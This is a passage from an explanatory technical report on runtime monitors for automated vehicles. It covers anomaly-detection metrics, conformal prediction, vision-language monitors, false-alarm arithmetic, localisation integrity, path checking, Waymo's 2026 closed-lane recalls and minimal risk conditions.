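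Even 0.8% looks less impressive when objects are counted instead of pixels. Chan and colleagues chose a threshold that balanced misses against false detections. When they required a 50% overlap between the marked area and an obstacle to count it as found, the same method missed 177 of 388 obstacles and marked 158 areas that weren't obstacles. A pixel count gives more weight to a cow close to the camera than to a distant tree stump, but the car needs to detect the stump while it still has room to stop.

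These scores are now out of date. The method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) links image features with language. On Lost and Found, a set of street images with small obstacles, it raised the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve rose much more, from 0.460 to 0.695. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so this measure is much more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when anomalies are rare. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to fewer false alarms in ordinary background.

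The AUROCs of 0.96 for strange objects and 0.70 for missed road users come from different sensors, and one was calculated over pixels and the other over whole frames. They are still consistent with the warning from Guérin and colleagues, since a monitor may be much better at recognising strange objects than the detector's mistakes.

### Conformal prediction

None of the scores described so far comes with a guarantee about how often the network will be wrong. Conformal prediction adds one by having the network output several answers when its confidence is low.

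Suppose engineers want the answer to include the true label 90% of the time. They take 999 labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. For each, they calculate 1 minus the probability the network gave the true label, so a large number means a bad prediction. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the 900th, which might be 0.85. From then on, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives 60% to car, 35% to van and 5% to bus, the output is "car or van".

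The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the 999. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the list includes the true label. This holds however poor the network is, although a poor network will produce long lists.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new image could have swapped places with any of the others. This assumption fails if the engineers collected their images on clear days and the car is now driving through fog. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists changes in weather, lighting and sensors as ways real driving could break the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the list might include the true label for 95% of cars but only 60% of cyclists. *Pitfalls of Conformal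 Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this weakness on medical images.

A list of labels doesn't help with a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, therefore apply a related method to the detector's confidence threshold. They choose the highest threshold τ that satisfies:

n ÷ (n + 1) × R(τ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

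Here n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the share of misses the engineers will accept. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects during calibration. The margin below 20% allows for the limited number of images.

When the researchers chose a threshold on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, above the 20% limit. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A planner that treated all of them as real objects could hardly move the car. On another set of images, with fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. The car must also identify the current condition to select the right threshold, and the researchers' camera-based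 weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

Taylor and colleagues propose letting engineers choose how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. If a possible object has a probability p of being real, ignoring it has an expected loss of λ × p, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The software should therefore keep it if p is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ). At λ = 9, it keeps anything with at least a 10% chance of being real. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the result depends on p being accurate in the current weather. So far, the researchers have set out a plan for evaluating the rule.

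A change in conditions doesn't always lead to more errors. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) used traffic slower than 5 metres per second to calibrate predictions of where vehicles would go, aiming to cover 90% of the true paths. On faster traffic, the predictions covered 99.8%, because vehicles on highways follow straighter paths.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from the COVID-19 period, suggests that a car would have difficulty recognising when its guarantee had failed. After conditions changed, predictions meant to be right 90% of the time were right between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Standard tests detected a change in every task but couldn't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones.

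### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can use general knowledge that a road dataset doesn't contain, for example that a stop sign printed on a billboard doesn't apply to traffic, or that a flat object across the lane at a fire scene may be a charged hose. But it takes time to answer, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a monitor's delay in reaching a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent.

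In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a monitor fast enough for a car. They asked Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B to answer with a single word, "Normal" or "Anomaly". Faster software and lower numerical precision cut the time per image from about 25 seconds to about half a second on a powerful graphics card. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 15 metres in half a second.

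On clips from a British hazard perception test, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards, or 77%, but also flagged 84 of 180 normal windows. Only 38% of its alarms were real. With one window every two seconds, as in the experiment, the same false alarm rate on ordinary roads would mean about 840 false alarms an hour.

Storing the model's numbers in a more compact form called NF4 made the model slightly faster, but it missed 59 of the 66 hazards. Its overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 69%. As in the Apollo experiments, accuracy is misleading when most cases are normal.

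The researchers consider their goal of 80% precision met because 82.8% of the monitor's alarms were real in a separate test on still images. But 79% of those images showed damaged roads, so a monitor that always answered "Anomaly" would have reached 79% precision. By the researchers' own targets, the monitor also detects too few hazards to be the only layer of safety.

An unusual scene doesn't always require an unusual response from the car. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) describes a monitor based on this idea. The model first watches part of a clip and decides whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then receives a description of what the car did and checks whether the two are compatible. The monitor should raise an alarm if the car stops on a highway because of a stop sign pictured on a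 billboard, but not if the car drives past the billboard, because it has then done nothing wrong.

Because such events are rare, the researchers used a video generator to make the clips. Some scenarios came from real incidents, including a Waymo recall of 3,791 vehicles that might drive onto flooded roads. On 235 clips, the two-step monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and wrongly flagged 15 of 125 correct ones. The same model, judging the video in one step, caught 59 and wrongly flagged 9.

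A variant with almost the same overall accuracy caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as the billboard, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real danger, such as the hose. The second kind of error is usually more dangerous. The results may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tried more than 30 wordings of its instruction on the same clips and chose one.

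This variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 1.4 kilometres before the monitor produced a result. Adejumo and colleagues present it as an offline method, and it could help engineers review recordings. A smaller model can produce results sooner, but the fast monitor in these two studies raised far more false alarms. The test clips were too different for a direct comparison.

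### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose a car processes 10 frames a second for 100 hours, or 3.6 million frames (10 × 3,600 × 100), and only 20 of them show a dangerous anomaly. Suppose also that its monitor detects 95% of dangerous frames and has a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than most of the results in this section.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
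| Dangerous frames | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless frames | about 36,000 | about 3,564,000 | 3,599,980 |

About one alarm in 1,900 is real. The car would get a false alarm every 10 seconds on average, and braking or pulling over each time would create new dangers. Yet a monitor with these rates would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.97. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare the danger is.

Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add one correct alarm. To make even half of the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 5 in a million.

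Real test data can be almost as lopsided. The lidar scans in *ReinSeg* (2026) contain about 193.9 million measured points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalous objects. A method that caught 95% of the anomalous points with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 83,000 points correctly and 1.9 million wrongly.

The same arithmetic applies to the road-damage test by Runwal and colleagues. Their monitor caught 47% of the damaged roads and wrongly flagged 38% of the normal ones. If only 1% of the images had shown damage instead of 79%, the share of alarms that were real would have fallen from 83% to about 1%.

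### Several alarms in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row, as the brake-pressure monitor did, and Runwal and colleagues recommend this for their own monitor. If each harmless frame independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The car would then have about 4 false alarms in 100 hours instead of 36,000. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel about 6 metres in that time.

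However, consecutive frames are not independent. A strange shadow that triggers the monitor in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36,000 false frames then form about 3,600 runs with an average length of 10 frames, and 81% of these runs last at least three frames. Requiring three alarms in a row leaves about 2,900 false alarms in 100 hours, or 29 an hour. Requiring ten leaves about 14 an hour and delays the response by 0.9 seconds, or 27 metres.

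| Alarms required in a row | False alarms in 100 hours if frames are independent | False alarms in 100 hours if errors persist | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 3,600 runs | None |
| 3 | About 4 | About 2,900 | 0.2 s |
| 10 | Practically none | About 1,400 | 0.9 s |

The 90% figure is illustrative, but real errors do cluster. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) found that a detector running on surveillance video began to undercount a group of people as they walked into a dark area. More frames from the same dark area would probably have repeated the error. In one *TRIM* experiment, extending the monitor's view from one frame to eight frames over 3.5 seconds lowered the FPR95 only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

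Misses can also persist from frame to frame. The 20 dangerous frames in the example could all show one mattress that stays in view for two seconds. If misses were independent, the monitor would almost certainly flag the mattress in three consecutive frames. But if the mattress resembles a patch of new asphalt, the monitor may miss it in all 20. A 95% detection rate can therefore mean that the monitor misses one mattress in twenty entirely, rather than a single harmless frame of each.

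Slow monitors have even less time to wait for repeated alarms. At the two-second spacing that Runwal and colleagues used, the third alarm in a row would come at least four seconds after the first, and by then a car at highway speed would have travelled another 120 metres.

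## Checks on position, lane and route

An automated driving system can detect every car and kerb correctly and still leave its lane because its estimate of its own position is off by half a metre. It can also stay in the middle of a lane that a road crew closed an hour earlier. Engineers have well-developed checks for position errors, many of them borrowed from aviation. Checking whether the car may still use the lane seems to be harder, and this problem led Waymo to recall its freeway-capable robotaxis twice in 2026.

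### Satellites, motion sensors, lane markings and a map

A satellite receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites and converts the times into distances. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds shifts a distance by 3 metres. The receiver needs four satellites, three for its position and one to correct its clock. With a fifth, it can detect that one distance doesn't fit the others, and with a sixth it can usually identify which one. This check works less well beside tall buildings, where reflections can lengthen several distances at once. Even in the open, ordinary GPS is accurate only to between 1 and 5 metres, according to *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), a study by engineers at Ford.

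Motion sensors measure acceleration, rotation and wheel speed, and software adds up the changes to estimate how far the car has moved. The sensors update often, which matters because a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres between updates if it gets only ten a second. Reid and colleagues recommend 200 updates a second at that speed, so that the car travels less than 20 centimetres between them. But the software also adds up the sensors' errors. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the estimated position is half a metre out after 10 seconds and 18 metres out after a minute.

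A camera can measure the car's distance to the lane markings on either side. This gives a good estimate of the car's sideways position but gives little information about how far along the road it is, because the dashes look alike.

Many driverless cars carry a high-definition map, a detailed record made in advance of kerbs, signs, walls and lane boundaries. Software shifts and rotates the current lidar measurements until they fit the map as closely as possible. This works well on a street with many distinct landmarks, but the walls of a tunnel look the same every few metres, so the measurements may fit equally well in several places.

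### Testing one source against another

Software usually combines these sources in a filter that alternates between two steps. It predicts the car's position from the last estimate and the motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with new measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Before it uses a measurement, it can test whether the measurement is believable:

Test value = |measured position − predicted position| ÷ √(σₘ² + σₚ²)

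Here σₘ and σₚ are the standard deviations, or typical errors, of the measurement and the prediction. Suppose the filter predicts that the car is 0.1 metres left of the lane centre, and the map comparison puts it 0.6 metres left. If both typical errors are 0.1 metres, the test value is 0.5 ÷ 0.14, or about 3.5, so a filter with a limit of 3 would reject the measurement.

If errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of correct measurements would also exceed the limit. At ten measurements a second, that is nearly 100 wrong rejections an hour. They do little harm because the next measurement arrives a tenth of a second later. The monitor therefore needs to raise an alarm only when rejections persist.

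The test is much weaker against errors that grow slowly. If reflected satellite signals push the measured position sideways by 2 centimetres at a time, each measurement may pass and move the estimate a little further from the true position. Eventually the filter may start rejecting correct measurements from the other sensors. Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing the results of two separate filters, for example one that uses satellites and another that uses lidar and the map. But if both filters use the same motion sensors, a fault in those sensors can cause errors in both.

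### When the road no longer matches the map

If the camera detects the lane markings half a metre to the right of where the map shows them, either the position estimate is wrong or somebody has repainted the road. Other landmarks can help distinguish the two. If the walls, signs and bridge pillars still match the map to within a few centimetres, the estimate is probably right and the markings have moved. If every landmark is off by half a metre in the same direction, the position estimate is probably wrong.

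This check is less reliable at roadworks, where crews may change the markings, signs and barriers together. On an open highway, that may leave few permanent landmarks to compare.

The map also has errors of its own. Reid and colleagues combine them with the car's error relative to the map:

σ²(position on Earth) = σ²(position relative to the map) + σ²(map)

If a car's estimated position is typically off by 6 centimetres relative to the map, and the map itself is typically off by 8 centimetres, the combined error is typically 10 centimetres. A car that takes both its landmarks and its lanes from the same map is affected mainly by the 6 centimetres, because an error that shifts the whole map moves both together. But when the software compares that position with one from satellites, it must also allow for the map's error, and the looser comparison catches fewer faults.

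### Position error and protection level

The position error is the distance between the car's estimated and true positions. The car can't measure it while driving, so the software calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a stated small probability. Engineers set an alert limit, the largest error the car can safely tolerate. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system should raise an alarm.

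The dangerous case is when the true error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level is still below it. Reid and colleagues call this hazardous misleading information. The integrity risk is the probability of this happening, usually per hour. The table gives illustrative cases for an alert limit of 0.60 metres.

| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.40 m | No alarm, and none needed |
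| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| 0.20 m | 0.80 m | False alarm |
| 0.70 m | 0.80 m | Correct alarm |
| 0.70 m | 0.40 m | Miss |

A system that always reported a protection level of 10 metres would almost never miss an error, but it would also never let the car drive. Engineers therefore also measure availability, the share of time that the protection level stays within the alert limit.

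If errors follow a normal distribution, an error exceeds 5.73 standard deviations about once in 100 million times, so a standard deviation of 10 centimetres gives a protection level of 57 centimetres. Real errors may not follow that distribution, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, if the software matches the lidar measurements to the wrong lane, the car's estimated position is suddenly 3.6 metres out. Such mistakes can be far more common than the normal distribution predicts, even if the error is usually 10 centimetres.

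### Where one failure in 100 million hours comes from

Reid and colleagues derive their permitted integrity risk from a safety target for the whole vehicle. They want automated cars to be about as safe per mile as commercial aviation, which was nearly a hundred times safer than American roads, so they set a target of 2 fatal crashes per 10 billion miles. Assuming that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash, the vehicle may have 2 failures per 100 million miles. They allocate half of these to the mechanical parts and half to the driving system, whose share includes one localisation failure per billion miles.

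One dangerous position failure in a billion miles is roughly one in 10 million to 100 million hours at speeds between 10 and 85 mph. The paper uses the stricter end of that range, which equals the ASIL D limit of 10 failures in a billion hours. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year in the period it studied, so even at one failure in a billion miles, a fully automated national fleet would have about 3,000 dangerous position failures a year, which would cause around 30 fatal crashes.

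The calculation depends on several judgements, especially the share of failures that kill someone. In US crash statistics, about one police-reported crash in 172 was fatal. The researchers rounded this to one in 100 to be cautious, but many minor failures are never reported to the police.

Road tests can hardly confirm such a small risk. A company would need about 300 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Four thousand robotaxis driving ten hours a day would take about 20 years, and any major software change could make the earlier hours less relevant. Engineers can instead base the safety case on two separate position estimates. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous error in a given hour, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But an outdated map or a motion sensor shared by both estimates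 could make them wrong at the same time, and the calculation would then greatly understate the risk.

### A 1.9-metre car in a 3.6-metre lane

A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has (3.6 − 1.9) ÷ 2 = 0.85 metres on each side. Suppose the car may stray 0.20 metres from its planned path, and engineers want to keep 0.15 metres between the car and the line. That leaves 0.50 metres for error in the car's estimate of its position.

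A heading error also reduces the sideways position error that the car can tolerate. If the estimated direction is wrong by 1.5 degrees, one end of the car is further sideways than the software calculates. Reid and colleagues use a rule of thumb for this extra distance, the car's length times the angle in radians, which gives about 0.13 metres for a car 4.9 metres long. That leaves 0.37 metres for sideways position error. If errors are normally distributed, the position estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.13 metres 95% of the time to meet that limit.

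*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets similar limits for cars with a supervising driver. But it allows one failure per million hours, a hundred times the rate Reid and colleagues allow.

| Case | Alert limit | Accuracy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Example above, highway | 0.37 m | 0.13 m |
| Reid and colleagues, mid-size car, freeway | 0.72 m | 0.24 m |
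| Reid and colleagues, largest passenger vehicles, freeway | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
| Reid and colleagues, largest passenger vehicles, local street | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, lane keeping, local street | 0.21 m | 0.08 m |

The example is stricter than the published freeway limits mainly because it subtracts steering error and a safety margin, while Reid and colleagues subtract only the heading error. Their limits keep the car inside its lane only if it also steers exactly down the middle. Identifying which lane or road the car is on takes less precision. In the study of supervised cars, the error limits on local streets are 0.89 metres for the lane and 1.93 metres for the road.

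These limits are small even compared with aviation's vertical alert limit of 5 metres for an automatic landing. Ordinary GPS can often identify the right road but can't keep a car within its lane. In 2019 Reid and colleagues judged that no single technology could meet their requirements in all conditions. Ford's research cars, which combined lidar, radar, cameras, satellites and motion sensors, could meet many of them, but their cost made production difficult. Driverless cars have since carried passengers on freeways in several American cities, which suggests that their normal accuracy is good enough but provides little evidence about errors that should occur only once in 100 million hours.

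### Checks on the planned path

Even with an accurate position, the planner can choose a bad path. A separate program can check the path before the car follows it, starting with whether the car can physically drive it. On a bend, the sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius. At 20 metres per second on a radius of 60 metres, the acceleration is 6.7 m/s², which tyres may manage on a dry road but probably not on a wet one. The program therefore needs an estimate of how slippery the road is.

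To check for collisions, the program moves an outline of the car along the path in short steps and tests whether it overlaps the predicted outline of any other object at the same moment. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres at a time, less than its own length, so the outlines leave no gaps. A similar test checks that the outline stays within the drivable area, which includes open lanes but not the pavement. Engineers can enlarge the outline by the protection level, so the car keeps further from the kerb when its position is less certain.

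Traffic rules are more awkward to check. A speed limit is easy to test, but a strict rule against crossing a solid line would leave the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry or make it ignore a police officer directing it across. Designers can add exceptions or rank the rules, for example by letting the car cross a line to avoid a collision. Each exception makes the checker more complicated, and a poor ranking can cause dangerous driving.

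The checker is best kept simple, because that is its main advantage. A planner may contain a neural network with millions of parameters that nobody can test in every situation. A checker that only accepts or rejects paths can be much shorter, and engineers may be able to prove that it applies its rules correctly. The planner can then be as complex as they like, provided the checker can reject its paths and the car has a safe alternative ready, such as braking in its lane.

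As with other monitors, a checker with fewer false alarms tends to miss more problems. A checker may also rely on the same list of objects as the planner. Designers can give the checker a simpler obstacle detector of its own, as in *Synergistic Simplex*, but that adds another part that can fail.

### The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead. It considers a bad case in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible, while the car behind first accelerates during its reaction time and only then brakes:

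d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, ρ its reaction time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b₁ its guaranteed braking rate. The car ahead has speed v₂ and can brake at up to b₂. If the formula gives a negative result, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and a is 2 m/s². The car behind can brake at 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 8. The car covers 15.25 metres while reacting and about 80 metres while braking, and the vehicle ahead needs about 56 metres to stop:

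15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 ≈ 39 metres

At that speed, 39 metres is a gap of 1.3 seconds. If the car is closer, it has to slow down. The required distance depends heavily on the braking values, and the rule doesn't cover a vehicle ahead that hits a wall and stops faster than b₂ allows.

The formula's guarantee also depends on perception having detected the vehicle and measured the speeds and distance correctly. The Intel Labs lidar check described earlier could miss a constant speed error, such as software reporting 15 metres per second for a car travelling at 11. With the same braking values and the car behind travelling at 15, the formula would then give a minimum gap of 15 metres instead of the correct 21.5, and the checker would approve a gap that is 6.5 metres too short.

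### A correct route into a closed lane

A vehicle can keep every required distance and still be in the wrong place. Software can check fairly easily whether the car is following its route by comparing its position with the planned sequence of lanes and turns. On a stacked interchange, it also has to determine which level the car is on. Reid and colleagues set the limit for height error at 1.47 metres, a third of the usual clearance between levels.

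A car can locate itself correctly and steer perfectly yet still enter a closed lane if the closure began after the company made its map. To detect the closure, the car needs current information about the road. Road authorities may announce planned works in advance, but crews can start early or change the layout. Cameras may detect signs, cones and flashing arrows. A lack of other traffic in the lane can also suggest a closure, although this is weak evidence late at night, when few cars are on the road.

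Cones are a particular problem for a checker that looks only for collisions, because a car can easily drive between them without touching anything. American guidance allows gaps of about 40 metres between cones along a closed lane on a 65 mph road. To reject a path through such a gap, the software has to recognise that the cones form a boundary and give that boundary enough weight.

### Waymo's June 2026 recall

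On 11 April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. The vehicles did not recognise the signs, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its vehicles learned of and responded to closures.

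The construction work in Phoenix was planned, so at least some information about it existed before the vehicles set off. Checking the route against a complete list of closures could have caught the problem without using the cameras.

On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. This time Waymo attributed the error to the software "inappropriately" prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

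In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride through a San Francisco construction zone in May. He saw signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. The article reports that police chased the car until it left the highway.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall the software on all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. The version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June described the repair only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and made more remote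 assistance available to vehicles that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and returning vehicles to freeways on 25 June.

The filing doesn't describe Waymo's internal monitors, and the fields for the cause and for any warning are blank, so it is unclear whether a monitor raised an alarm in any of the 13 events. The two stated causes would require different checks. If the software didn't recognise the zone, a path checker using the same perception would probably have accepted the path too. If it recognised the cones but gave another hazard priority, a separate checker with a firm rule against entering closed lanes might have rejected the path. The new software drives more slowly inside a suspected zone, which suggests that the old software did too little once a vehicle was already there, though this is also an inference. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*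 (2026) describes a similar problem in Waymo's flooded-road recall, in which a vehicle might detect the hazard and slow but not stop.

### The November 2026 recall

The vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The November recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

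The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described two events. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. The patrol cars had temporarily changed where the Waymo was allowed to drive, but no map or cones marked the change.

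Around 6 November, Waymo changed its operating area to reduce its vehicles' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three vehicles still drove through sections that workers had marked with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The published accounts don't make clear whether Waymo's list of closures was incomplete or the vehicles entered the closed lanes for another reason.

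On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). According to CBS News, the DMV pointed out that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May events.

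Waymo filed the recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. According to the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company explained that in "unusual circumstances" a vehicle may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. That explanation is less informative than the June filing, because it leaves unclear whether the system failed to recognise the closure or recognised it but gave it too little weight.

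The June repair didn't solve the problem, but it may have made the incidents rarer. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts can't show whether the risk per mile fell, because they don't include the number of freeway miles driven in each period, and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for vehicles that might not respond correctly to police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The software may have discarded the directions when it could no longer detect the officer, much as the monitor in the Apollo experiment stopped its alarm when the deer left the radar's field of view. Waymo had already finished the update for this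 recall on 6 November.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair for the closed-lane problem. In the meantime, it kept its vehicles off freeways, Rivers reports. The ban will remain in California until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

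## What the vehicle does after an alarm

Waymo could keep its whole fleet off freeways while its engineers worked on a repair, but a vehicle that is moving when a monitor raises an alarm has to respond within seconds, using whatever parts still work. A correct alarm may do no good if the vehicle responds badly.

### Five possible responses

The mildest response is to keep driving with restrictions. A robotaxi that loses one of two overlapping cameras on its left side might avoid lane changes to the left, stay below 35 mph and drive to a depot after dropping off its passenger.

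Slowing down helps against many dangers, including ones the monitor can't identify. The car in the glare example needed about 64 metres to brake to a stop from 30 metres per second, but would need only 29 metres from 20 metres per second. On a motorway, however, a vehicle travelling at half the speed of surrounding traffic is also a danger.

The vehicle can also request help from a person, who at Levels 2 and 3 is the driver. A driverless vehicle can request remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from somebody elsewhere who doesn't steer it continuously. Either way, the person takes time to respond, and the vehicle has to keep driving or wait somewhere until then.

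Pulling over takes the vehicle out of traffic, but the sensors have to cover the next lane and the shoulder, the software has to find a free space, and the steering and brakes have to keep working until the vehicle gets there. Stopping in the lane requires much less. A car that has lost its side sensors can usually still brake in its lane, but it is then in the path of the vehicles behind it.

These responses run from least to most disruptive to the trip. A more disruptive response isn't necessarily safer, and the last one can easily be the worst choice.

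### Operational design domain and minimal risk condition

Even when nothing has broken, a vehicle may have to end its trip because it has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. That domain might be limited to mapped city streets, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy snow. A vehicle can therefore leave it while still on a mapped street, if heavy snow starts during the trip. Some limits are easy to check, since the vehicle can measure its speed and usually its location. Others require an estimate, such as how hard it is snowing or how deep the water on the road is.

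The vehicle should then try to reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Its examples of why a trip might not continue include a mechanical breakdown, an automated driving system failure, the vehicle leaving its design domain, and a driver ignoring a request to take over.

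Stopping doesn't remove all risk, because other vehicles can hit a stopped vehicle and it can block an ambulance. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s were stationary in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, when other vehicles hit them from behind. Both drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says Tesla reported to NHTSA that a driver assistance system was engaged in each car. But the company redacted the narrative, the software version and the field about the operating area. The public reports therefore don't show why the cars stopped, so the crashes aren't evidence that a monitor or an emergency response stopped them.

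Whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition depends on how the term is defined. A 2022 article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including failures of the driving system. The expected condition is the best state a working driving system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road.

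If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the vehicle may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane is attainable, but the driving system has failed to reach the expected condition, which is still a stop on the shoulder.

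The distinction helps separate Level 3 from Level 4. Level 3 systems typically stop in the lane when the driver doesn't respond. If any stop counted as a minimal risk condition, a system that could only brake in its own lane would always achieve one and would therefore qualify as Level 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) instead uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" in its example of a Level 3 car stopping in its lane.

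A weakness of the proposal, acknowledged in the article, is that engineers would have to decide which parts belong to the driving system and which to the rest of the vehicle. The answer isn't obvious for a part such as a brake actuator.

Regulators haven't settled the matter either. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal on the UN's automated driving rules, pointed out that their text required no report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, and didn't define an unsafe place. The proposal uses the newer term "mitigated risk condition", which doesn't suggest that the risk is as low as possible.

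### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 sets the order and timing of responses for automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. When such a system reaches its limits, it must first ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The manoeuvre may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

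The regulation originally allowed these systems to drive at up to 60 km/h. In 2022, the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). In 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s², roughly the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres.

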